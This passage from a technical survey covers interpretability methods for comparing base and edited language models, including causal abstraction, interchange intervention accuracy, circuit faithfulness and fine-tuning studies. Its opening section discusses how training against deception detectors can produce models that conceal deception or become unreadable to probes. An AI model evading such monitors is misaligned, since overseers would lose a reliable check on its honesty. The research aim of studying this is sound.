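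They also edited the same facts in three rounds, inserting the correct answers, then false ones, then the correct ones again. For AlphaEdit, the share of correct choices fell from 79.4% after the first round to 56.8% after the third. For RLEdit, it fell from 41.9% to 27.8%. UltraEdit's score fell less, from 37.3% to 34.2%. Editing a fact back may not return the model to its earlier state, so a developer who wants to undo an edit should restore the saved weights. These results come from one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

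### The dispute over training on internals

Using a model's internals in training is controversial because it might stop a detector from responding to a behaviour that is still there. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes both and agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but defends some forms of it.

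Training a model against a lie detector risks losing an independent test of its honesty. Developers already train models to produce acceptable answers, so those answers are limited evidence of what a model would do elsewhere. A lie detector that reads activations is more informative if training has never pushed the model to satisfy it. After such training, the detector might find no deception because the model is honest or because the detector has stopped working. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found that training against a deception detector can produce models that conceal deception, though it can also produce honest ones.

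In an essay, Goodfire, which is developing ways to train models with interpretability, accepts that careless versions of the technique fail like this but argues that better versions do not. For example, it reports that in its work on hallucinations, the probe that provided the reward could still detect hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

Prasad and colleagues' evidence for this claim is a little weaker because they used separate probes for monitoring and for reward. In the trained model, 85% of the claims their monitoring system flagged were hallucinations, though it missed nearly half of all hallucinations. But training never directly rewarded or penalised the output of the monitoring probes. The reward came from the probes that grade corrections and retractions, and the evidence that those still work on the trained model comes from only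 one training run. For the monitoring probes, the researchers don't report the same measures before and after training. They give a score of 0.94 on the original model, where 1 is perfect, but this is on a different scale and with the factual claims already marked, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy the probes lost.

The case for researching these methods is still good. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and experiments are needed to show whether measures of a model's internals fail more easily than others. Interpretability is also not yet reliable enough to be the main safety test, so it's unclear how much developers would lose if training made it less reliable. The risk probably also depends on the method. If training uses one fixed probe, researchers may be able to train a new one afterwards. Repeatedly updating the probe during training seems more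 dangerous, because it pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. The main objection to this research is that a developer who finds such a method useful may adopt it before anyone has shown that it is safe.

A compromise is to use some methods in training and keep others for testing. Goodfire suggests using tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, during training and reserving slower, more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals, for a final test. This works only if the reserved method can still work when the one used in training fails. Goodfire acknowledges that current tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. Someone therefore has to measure whether the reserved method still works after training.

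Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on a small scale with Gemma-3-1B. They had the model write several replies to each of thousands of toxic comments, used either a text classifier or probes to pick the most and least toxic replies, and trained the model to prefer the least toxic. They then tested two probes held out of training and two new ones trained on the fine-tuned model's activations. The table shows how well these probes separated toxic from non-toxic replies, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

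| What chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | Held-out probes | Newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, the probes did worst after the training that hadn't used probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer replies that a probe scores favourably makes the model more likely to keep the information the probe relies on. The probes also scored replies the model had written before training, so the model couldn't improve its score by changing its activations.

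Another, more direct method trained the model on toxic text with a penalty for activations that a probe classified as toxic. The probes used in training then became slightly less accurate, scoring 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after the same training without a penalty. Newly trained probes scored 0.957 to 0.973, so the activations still contained information about toxicity. The penalty reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%.

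Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once, on a very small model. Their held-out probes were of the same type as the probes used in training and read the same layer. Toxicity is also easy to recognise in text, so the results may not apply to deception. But the result for the text classifier suggests that a detector kept out of training may still stop working, since ordinary training on outputs can change the activations it reads.

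## How to measure whether causal structure is preserved

A probe can show that an edited model's activations still contain some piece of information, but not that the model still uses it. To test whether the model still computes its answers the same way, a researcher has to intervene on the computation in both the original and edited models and compare the effects. This requires a precise definition of "the same way", usually causal abstraction.

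### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, but *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that this complete low-level knowledge explains very little to a human reader. A useful explanation is a short algorithm with a few named variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each variable corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the corresponding activations affects the network's output.

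Suppose a model can add three numbers, $a + b + c$, and a researcher suspects that it first calculates $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. She can test this with an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs. On the source input (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9. On the receiving input (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the answer is 6. If she sets $S$ to 9 in the suspected algorithm on the receiving input, the result is 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same in the network, she runs it on (4, 5, 6), saves the activation that she thinks holds $S$, and pastes it into the same place during the run on (1, 2, 3). If she is right about the algorithm and the activation, the network should answer 12.

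This is activation patching with a stricter prediction. The expected answer, 12, is wrong for both inputs, so the network is unlikely to output it unless the patch changed part of the calculation and left the rest unchanged.

This pair of inputs has a flaw, though. If the network actually calculated $b + c$ first, the patch would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. The same happens with $a + c$, because each number in the source is exactly 3 more than the one it replaces. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the possibilities give different answers:

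| What the pasted activation holds | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| $a$ alone | 9 |
| $a + b$ | 13 |
| $a + c$ | 15 |
| $b + c$ | 16 |
| The final total | 19 |

The inputs chosen for a test determine which explanations it can rule out. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that careless sampling can leave out crucial cases.

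### Interchange intervention accuracy

A single match could be luck, so researchers test many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network's patched answer}_i = \text{algorithm's patched answer}_i\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Geiger and colleagues note that if the source and receiving inputs are always the same, IIA is ordinary accuracy, since the patch changes nothing. Ordinary accuracy thus covers only the cases in which all internal variables come from the same input.

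The following numbers are invented, but they show how an edit could change the calculation without affecting the benchmark score.

| | Base model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 sums | 99% | 99% |
| IIA on 1,000 pairs | 96% | 60% |

Both models answer 990 sums correctly. But when the researcher patches $S$, the base model gives the predicted answer 960 times and the edited model only 600 times. Perhaps the edited model now adds $b$ and $c$ first on some sums. No test of its answers could reveal this, because $a + (b + c)$ always equals $(a + b) + c$. If the 400 failures look like the 16 in the earlier table, the model has probably changed the order of addition. If they look like the 6, it may no longer use the patched activation, or a backup route may make up for the patch.

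The meaning of an IIA of 60% also depends on the task. When the task is adding numbers, a network will rarely give the predicted answer by chance, but if the only possible answers are true and false, guessing could score about 50%.

### Finding the variable

So far the researcher has simply known where to find $S$. In practice a network may spread it over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the directions that hold it. If a single direction $d$ of length 1 is enough, the patched activation is

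$$h' = h + (h_{\text{source}} \cdot d - h \cdot d)\,d$$

This is the clamping formula from feature steering, with the value on the source input as the target. DAS starts from random directions and trains them, without changing the network, until patching them gives the answers the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures IIA on new input pairs.

To compare a base model with an edited one, the researcher must decide whether to reuse the base model's directions or search again. If she reuses them, IIA may fall only because the edit moved $S$ to a slightly different direction. If she searches again, DAS may find the new direction, but it may also find some other way to match the algorithm, so both tests are worth doing. In the invented example, suppose a new search raises the edited model's IIA from 60% to 95%. The model probably still calculates $S$ but represents it in a different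 direction. If IIA stays at 60%, either the model has largely stopped using $S$ or the search has failed.

### Four ways to compare a base and an edited model

The table shows how many times a researcher must run the models to apply each measure to 1,000 pairs of inputs. The count for the patching effects is based on testing the 208 attention heads of Gemma-2-2B one at a time.

| Measure | Model runs | Needs a stated algorithm? |
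|---|---|---|
| Change in IIA | 4,000 | Yes |
| Correlation of patching effects | 420,000 | No |
| Overlap of the most important components | None beyond those for the correlation | No |
| Patching between models, both directions | 4,000 | Only for the stricter version |

**Change in IIA** is the simplest to define:

$$\Delta\text{IIA} = \text{IIA}_{\text{edited}} - \text{IIA}_{\text{base}}$$

The table doesn't count the work of searching for directions, and writing the algorithm may be harder still. Addition has an obvious algorithm, but nobody has a comparable one for giving honest advice. The measure also doesn't test any variable that the algorithm leaves out. Even for the variables it covers, an average can hide changes. If both models have an IIA of 90% but fail on entirely different pairs, then on 20% of pairs one model matches the algorithm and the other doesn't. Comparing the models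 pair by pair would reveal this.

**The correlation of patching effects** doesn't require an algorithm. The researcher patches one component at a time and measures the effect $s_i$ on the output, averaged over the pairs. She then correlates the effects in the two models:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i^{\text{base}} - \bar{s}^{\text{base}})(s_i^{\text{edited}} - \bar{s}^{\text{edited}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i^{\text{base}} - \bar{s}^{\text{base}})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i^{\text{edited}} - \bar{s}^{\text{edited}})^2}}$$

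Here $\bar{s}$ is the average effect over all components. Attribution patching needs less computation because it uses gradients to estimate all the effects in a few passes per pair, but it is less accurate. A uniform change in the size of the effects doesn't change the correlation. If the effects of four heads fall from (4, 2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 0.5, 0), $r$ is still 1, although every head that mattered now has half the effect and another route may account for the rest. The correlation also compares only how much the output depends on each head, not what the head does.

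**The overlap of the most important components** compares the $k$ components with the largest effects in each model. If these sets are $T_{\text{base}}$ and $T_{\text{edited}}$, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|T_{\text{base}} \cap T_{\text{edited}}|}{|T_{\text{base}} \cup T_{\text{edited}}|}$$

If the two models have 15 of their top 20 heads in common, the sets contain 25 different heads altogether, and $J$ is 0.6. Two random sets of 20 from 208 heads would have about two in common, which gives a $J$ of about 0.05. $J$ also depends on the cut-off. The 20th and 21st heads may have almost the same effect and swap places because of noise, which lowers $J$ even though the causal structure hasn't changed. A head can also stay in the top 20 while its function changes, which $J$ does not detect.

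**Patching between models** means pasting an activation from one model into the other. The two models need activations of the same size, which is usually the case if one is an edited copy of the other. In the stricter version, the researcher runs the edited model on the source input $s_i$, pastes the activation for $S$ into the base model's run on $x_i$, and checks the answer:

$$X_{\text{edited}\to\text{base}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{base}(x_i;\, h \leftarrow h^{\text{edited}}(s_i)) = \text{algorithm}(x_i;\, S \leftarrow S(s_i))\right]$$

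She then repeats this in the other direction, because the edited model might still calculate $S$ in a form that the base model can use, but not use it itself. A simpler version gives both models the same text and checks only whether the behaviour changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did this by pasting the base model's layer-20 activations into their misaligned model, and its misaligned answers disappeared.

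Patching between models can fail even when both follow the same algorithm, if the edit changed the directions that store the algorithm's variables. Pasting a whole activation vector can also succeed for the wrong reason, because the vector contains much more than $S$. In the simpler version, the donor's activation might already contain its final answer, which the receiving model merely passes on.

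### Why similar activations aren't enough

A researcher could instead give both models the same text and measure how similar their activations are, for instance by cosine similarity or by how accurately a linear map converts one model's activations into the other's. These comparisons need no patching, but they don't test whether causal structure is preserved.

If an edit changes only the layers after layer 20, the original and edited models have identical activations at layer 20 on any given text, so their similarity there is perfect even if the later layers have stopped using $S$. An edit can also change activations in directions that later layers ignore, which lowers their similarity without affecting the answer. Measuring similarity is a reasonable way to find layers worth investigating, but only an intervention can show whether the model's answer depends on the difference.

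### Circuit faithfulness

The overlap measure compares lists of components. A stricter test is whether the components on a list can produce the behaviour together. A circuit is faithful if the model behaves much as usual when the experimenter disables everything outside it, typically by replacing those activations with ones from an input that has a different answer. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

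$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything disabled and 4.2 for the circuit, then $f$ is 3.2/4, or 0.8.

More isn't always better, because $f$ can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that work against the behaviour, like the attention heads that suppressed the nesting rule in Li and colleagues' bracket models. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. One score is the area under the curve of $f$, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1:

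$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that uses a fraction $k$ of the connections, and a CMD of 0 is best. CMD is suitable for comparing a base model with an edited one, because a careful edit should also preserve the components that suppress a behaviour.

To compare a base model with its edited version, a researcher can find the circuit in the base model and measure the faithfulness $f$ of the same components in the edited model. If $f$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the edited model probably relies more on components outside the old circuit. If $f$ stays at 0.9, the old circuit is still sufficient, but its components may contribute in different proportions.

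### What MIB found

MIB tests how well methods locate circuits and variables. It uses four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the correct name, in this case "Mary".

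In Qwen-2.5-0.5B, estimating the effect of each connection from gradients produced much better circuits than patching each connection separately, even though patching measures the effect exactly. The table shows circuit-model distance, where lower is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
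| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of the difference. It also tests each connection alone, so it can miss the effect of removing several together. Attribution patching with integrated gradients averages the estimate over several steps between the two inputs. One variant of it was the best method overall, but it did much better on simple tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, its distance was 0.00 on IOI but 0.22 on the harder set of school science questions.

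These errors matter when comparing models, since two circuits may differ only because the method failed in one of them. A researcher should at least use the same method and examples for both models, and check how much the circuit changes when she repeats the search in the base model.

The part of MIB on variables measures IIA. For addition, the proposed variable is the carry. Adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't, so patching the carry from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. For multiple-choice questions, one variable is the position of the right answer in the list. The table gives the average IIA over the model's layers, with the best layer in brackets.

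| Where the method looks for the variable | Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 76% (88%) | 52% (66%) |
| Selected neurons | 63% (80%) | 52% (64%) |
| Selected SAE features | 54% (70%) | 41% (60%) |
| The whole activation vector | 43% (74%) | 35% (46%) |

DAS was the best method overall, although selected neurons did better for the carry in Gemma. SAE features were no better than neurons. The comparison slightly favours DAS because it learns directions for each variable, whereas an SAE's dictionary is trained without any task in mind and may not contain a suitable feature. But a researcher who wants to test a particular variable has little reason to insist on SAE features.

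Llama answers 95% of the additions correctly, and MIB excludes the ones it gets wrong, yet the best IIA for the carry is only 66%. The model may not carry digits as people do, or the methods may all have failed to find the right directions. Either way, this would be a poor starting point for checking an edit, because a further fall in IIA might only mean that a bad explanation had become slightly worse. A change in IIA is much easier to interpret when the algorithm fits the base model well.

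A follow-up competition improved the results for finding variables. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, attribute the gains to low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the activations. Non-linear methods may find variables that DAS can't, but they can also appear to find variables that the model doesn't have.

### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

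DAS is limited to straight directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any such map is allowed, then under a few fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations.

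Roughly, the proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm's output. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and produce an activation that makes the network give that output. IIA is then 100%, whether or not the network computes anything like $S$.

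Sutter and colleagues found that such maps are also learnable in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI. Their algorithm had one inner variable, for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, IIA was perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only started to learn the task at about step 3,000. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

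This is a strong objection to treating a high IIA as proof. Restricting the map to be linear avoids the problem but assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, which some models don't always do. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about how complex a probe should be, which produced several partial remedies. For example, researchers can check how well the map could memorise answers, or report accuracy together with the map's complexity. The results on random models also suggest training the same kind of map on an untrained network as a control. If IIA is just as high there, the map is too flexible.

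Comparing two models with a single fixed map is somewhat safer, since the map can't adapt to the edited model. But if the map overfits details of the base model, a harmless edit could disturb those details and lower IIA. Choosing the simplest map that works well in the base model reduces both risks.

### Several explanations can fit one model

Even with strict rules, more than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit.

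One study found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a series of simple logical steps. Starting from the algorithm didn't give a unique explanation either. The study tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match their variables to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

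Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and nobody can repeat the full count in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, so the problem isn't limited to XOR.

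They suggest first deciding what the explanation is for. If it only has to predict what an intervention will do, several explanations may be equally acceptable. Finding a unique explanation requires stricter criteria, such as accounting for the components it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

Several explanations can fit the same model equally well, but this is less of a problem for comparing models than for explaining one. If an explanation fits the base model but not the edited one, something about the response to interventions has changed, even if other explanations also fit the base model. If the same explanation fits both models, a researcher can conclude less, because another explanation that fits the base model might fail on the edited one. Testing several explanations makes a pass more convincing. Searching for a new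 circuit in each model is riskier, because the search could pick different circuits from the same large set of valid ones and make two identical models look different.

### Activations the model never produces by itself

All the causal measures assume that a patched network works roughly as it normally does. But a patch combines parts of two activations, and the result may be unlike anything the network produces by itself. Suppose the network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured shifts away from the natural range under interventions using DAS, SAEs and patches based on average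 differences.

Some of these shifts are harmless, such as those in directions that later layers ignore. Others activate a route that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes of input:

- **Class A** produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- **Class B** produces (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

A neuron in the next layer computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$ and is active only if the result is positive. The result is 0 for class A and −1 or −2 for class B, so the neuron is never active on natural inputs. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The result is now 0.5, so the neuron becomes active, and it alone makes the network answer "class A". Real class A inputs never use this neuron, so the experiment only appears to show how the network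 recognises class A.

A patch can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the example, the same patch produces "class A" or a third class, depending on a separate context value. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting how far each intervention moves the activations from their natural range.

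Unnatural activations can make two models look different when they aren't, or make both pass a test for the wrong reason. If an edit changes how a normally unused neuron responds, patching may give different results even though the two models handle all natural inputs in the same way. Both models may also pass because the patch activates the same unused route in each. When patching between models, an activation that is normal in the edited model may be abnormal in the base model.

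As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that keeps the patched activation close to the average of natural activations in which the variables have the same values. In the addition example, patching $S$ = 10 into (1, 2, 3) should give an activation similar to those for (4, 6, 3) and (5, 5, 3), where $a + b$ is also 10 and $c$ is also 3. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering IIA. In tests on synthetic data, a version of the penalty also helped the directions work on new classes. The penalty discourages both harmless and harmful shifts, and the researchers say they have no reliable way to tell them apart.

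### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

A more ambitious proposal avoids having to write down an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then check whether two variants of the same model have more similar activations than variants of different models. If $p_1$ is the share of trials in which this is true for variants of the first model, and $p_2$ is the same share for the second, the score is

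$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, both shares are about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they built to use known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting models. On IOI, where earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits, congruity averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families.

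The method uses similarity between activations, but comparing whole sets of variants makes it more informative than comparing two models. It still depends on finding the right circuit, because altering a component that matters would produce a variant that no longer works in the same way. The formula could also give a perfect score to two sets that are clearly different. If the first model's variants are all very alike and the second's vary widely around them, $p_1$ could be 1 and $p_2$ could be 0. Reporting the two shares separately would avoid this problem. These experiments compare hand-built or separately trained models, whereas an edited model starts as a copy of its base, so the method may need to detect much smaller differences.

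## What fine-tuning has been found to do to circuits

A drop in IIA or in the overlap of important heads is hard to interpret without knowing how much a circuit changes under ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the studies below found that the heads a model relied on before fine-tuning still mattered afterwards, and that fine-tuning added to them or made them work better. The clearest exception is tasks that the base model did badly.

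### A wrapper over the old capability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers whose abilities they could control. They trained one model to count how often a given letter appears in a string. The letter was almost always *a* and very rarely *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, in some runs using only strings that had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get these right by counting the *a*'s as before and adding 1.

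The model seems to have learned the shortcut. It did well only on strings where the shortcut worked, and a linear probe could still read the number of *a*'s from its activations. When Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to improve performance on the old task, the model could count *a*'s again and became worse at the new task. They call this kind of small, local change a wrapper. If the old capability computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ in this case adds 1.

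They also tested how quickly an old behaviour returns. They took language models that could write children's stories with a plot twist and fine-tuned them to stop. The most effective training method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model never trained on such stories. They then trained this model and the control to write twists.

| Training steps | Twists, after suppression | Twists, control model |
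|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |

The suppressed model relearned the behaviour faster, so it must have kept some of what the behaviour requires. The other training methods left twists in 31–69% of stories, so they hadn't suppressed the behaviour very well.

Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned with a tenth or a hundredth of the original learning rate, and found stronger evidence for wrappers at the lower rate. In a model built by hand to count letters, the higher rate changed which letters the attention heads attended to, but only when the data offered no shortcut.

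A wrapper is hard to test for because it changes the model's answer while leaving almost all of the base model's circuit intact. Checking only the part that counts *a*'s would reveal nothing wrong, so the test also has to cover what happens between that part and the output.

### A circuit that grew

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied a much larger model, Llama-7B, and three fine-tuned versions of it. The task was to remember what was in each of seven boxes. A prompt might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end "Box F contains the". Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%.

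In the base model, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group appears to gather information about the text's structure. The second works out the position of the right object in the list, and the third passes that position to the last token. The fourth uses the position to find the object and copy its name. In all four models, the researchers then replaced the output of every head outside this circuit with its average.

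| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, base model's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. The base model's circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, and it works better in the arithmetic models. But it accounts for less than half of their 16-point improvement. The researchers also searched those two models from scratch and found a circuit of 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

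The researchers also patched between models, giving both the same text. When they replaced the outputs of Llama-7B's object-fetching heads with those from either arithmetic model, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model. This could only work if the two models represent the object in much the same way, which is encouraging for patching between a base model and an edited copy.

The circuit's faithfulness, measured here as its accuracy divided by the whole model's, fell from 1.00 in Llama-7B to 0.88 in FLoat-7B. The model had improved and still solved the task in the same way, with extra heads, but a tester might mistake the lower score for damage.

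### The same heads after three kinds of training

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) compared several ways of training the same starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how their rewards compare.

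They studied whether the model follows a statement in the prompt that contradicts a fact it has memorised. To find the heads responsible, they switched off each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn and selected the eight with the largest effect when switched off. They repeated this search in six of their nine trained models. The table shows four of those six. The percentages exclude answers that didn't clearly follow either the prompt or the memorised fact.

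| Training | Answers that follow the prompt | Base model's top 8 heads still in the top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | 56.9% | 8 |
| SFT, no contradictions in the data | 58.3% | 7 |
| SFT, mostly contradictions | 62.0% | 7 |
| DPO | 64.6% | 7 |

Two random sets of eight heads would usually have none in common. The heads are also fairly specific to the contradiction task. Removing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer, measured as a difference in logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens), by 6.76 on that task but by only 0.35 on a matched fact-recall task. Removing the top eight heads for recall reduced the preference by 6.79 on the recall task and 1.90 on the contradiction task. The recall heads presumably affect the contradiction task more than the contradiction heads affect recall because a remembered fact is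 one side of the contradiction.

But the number of shared heads is a poor measure of how much the behaviour has changed. On questions like those in its training data, the DPO model followed the prompt 96.4% of the time, up from 58.6%, but shared seven of its top eight heads with the base model. The GRPO model's behaviour had hardly changed, and it shared all eight.

Gupta and Gupta also calculated a steering direction for following the prompt, using only the model's activations before training. It was very similar to the directions they found in the trained models. Subtracting it from the DPO model's activations cut the share of answers that followed the prompt to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. In the model trained on contradictions with SFT, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%.

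They conclude that the gains from training depend largely on machinery the model already had. Subtracting the direction is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it left both trained models below the untrained model's score of about 47% on this measure, so it must have removed some of the original ability as well as the gains. It shows that the trained models still need the direction, but not that training worked by strengthening it. Adding the direction to the untrained model is a better test of whether training worked that way, and it reproduced 35% of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects.

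Their first estimate of one of these effects was much too low because they counted only answers that clearly followed either the prompt or the model's memory, and steering changes which answers are clear. Using a fixed list of questions raised the estimate from 4 percentage points to 16.

### The parts that change most

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the important parts of an edited model can be found by looking for the largest changes, in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned each of four models, with up to 7 billion parameters, separately on six datasets covering sentiment, translation and answering questions about a text.

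To measure change, they compared where each attention head looked before and after training:

$$\Delta A = \text{average of } \text{KL}\left(A^{\text{before}} \,\|\, A^{\text{after}}\right)$$

Here $A$ is how a head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, and KL is the KL divergence between the two versions. Attribution patching was used to find the 400 connections that mattered most in each fine-tuned model, and a layer's importance is the sum of their scores in that layer. Changes in attention were spread over many layers, while importance was concentrated in a few. The most important layers were often not those where attention changed most.

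Gupta and Gupta also found that the weights had moved further in both SFT models trained without contradictions than in both DPO models, even though the DPO models' behaviour had changed much more.

In an exploratory experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, a researcher studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter to give bad medical advice. The researcher searched 1,008 attention heads and MLP slices for a set whose activations could be replaced with the original model's to make the advice safe, and selected 17 attention heads. With their activations replaced, 27 of 36 answers were safe, compared with 3 without the patch and 30 from the original model.

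The adapter had changed only MLP weights, so the weights of these 17 heads were identical in both models. The heads presumably behaved differently because their inputs from earlier layers had changed. Someone who inspected only the changed weights would have missed them. Across all the parts tested, there was a slight negative correlation between how much the adapter had changed a part and how much that part affected the advice.

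In the same experiment, adding a "bad advice" direction to the original model eliminated its preference for safe answers on multiple-choice questions. But when the model wrote its own answers, 9 of 15 were still safe, compared with 12 for a random direction and 14 without steering. The experiment used one random seed and a language model as the judge, so these numbers are only suggestive. A second run on a Llama model also worked, but only after the researcher adjusted the search.

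### Components that two tasks share

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on one task usually made it worse at tasks of a different kind, and the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important connections. But sharing connections isn't harmful in itself. In Llama-3.2-1B, two sentiment datasets shared about 40% of these connections, and training on one improved performance on the other by 52%. In one case, sentiment and translation shared 34%, and training on sentiment almost destroyed the model's ability to translate.

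The researchers tested whether the shared components caused the losses by freezing them and training the rest of the model. The table shows how much this improved performance on the second task compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

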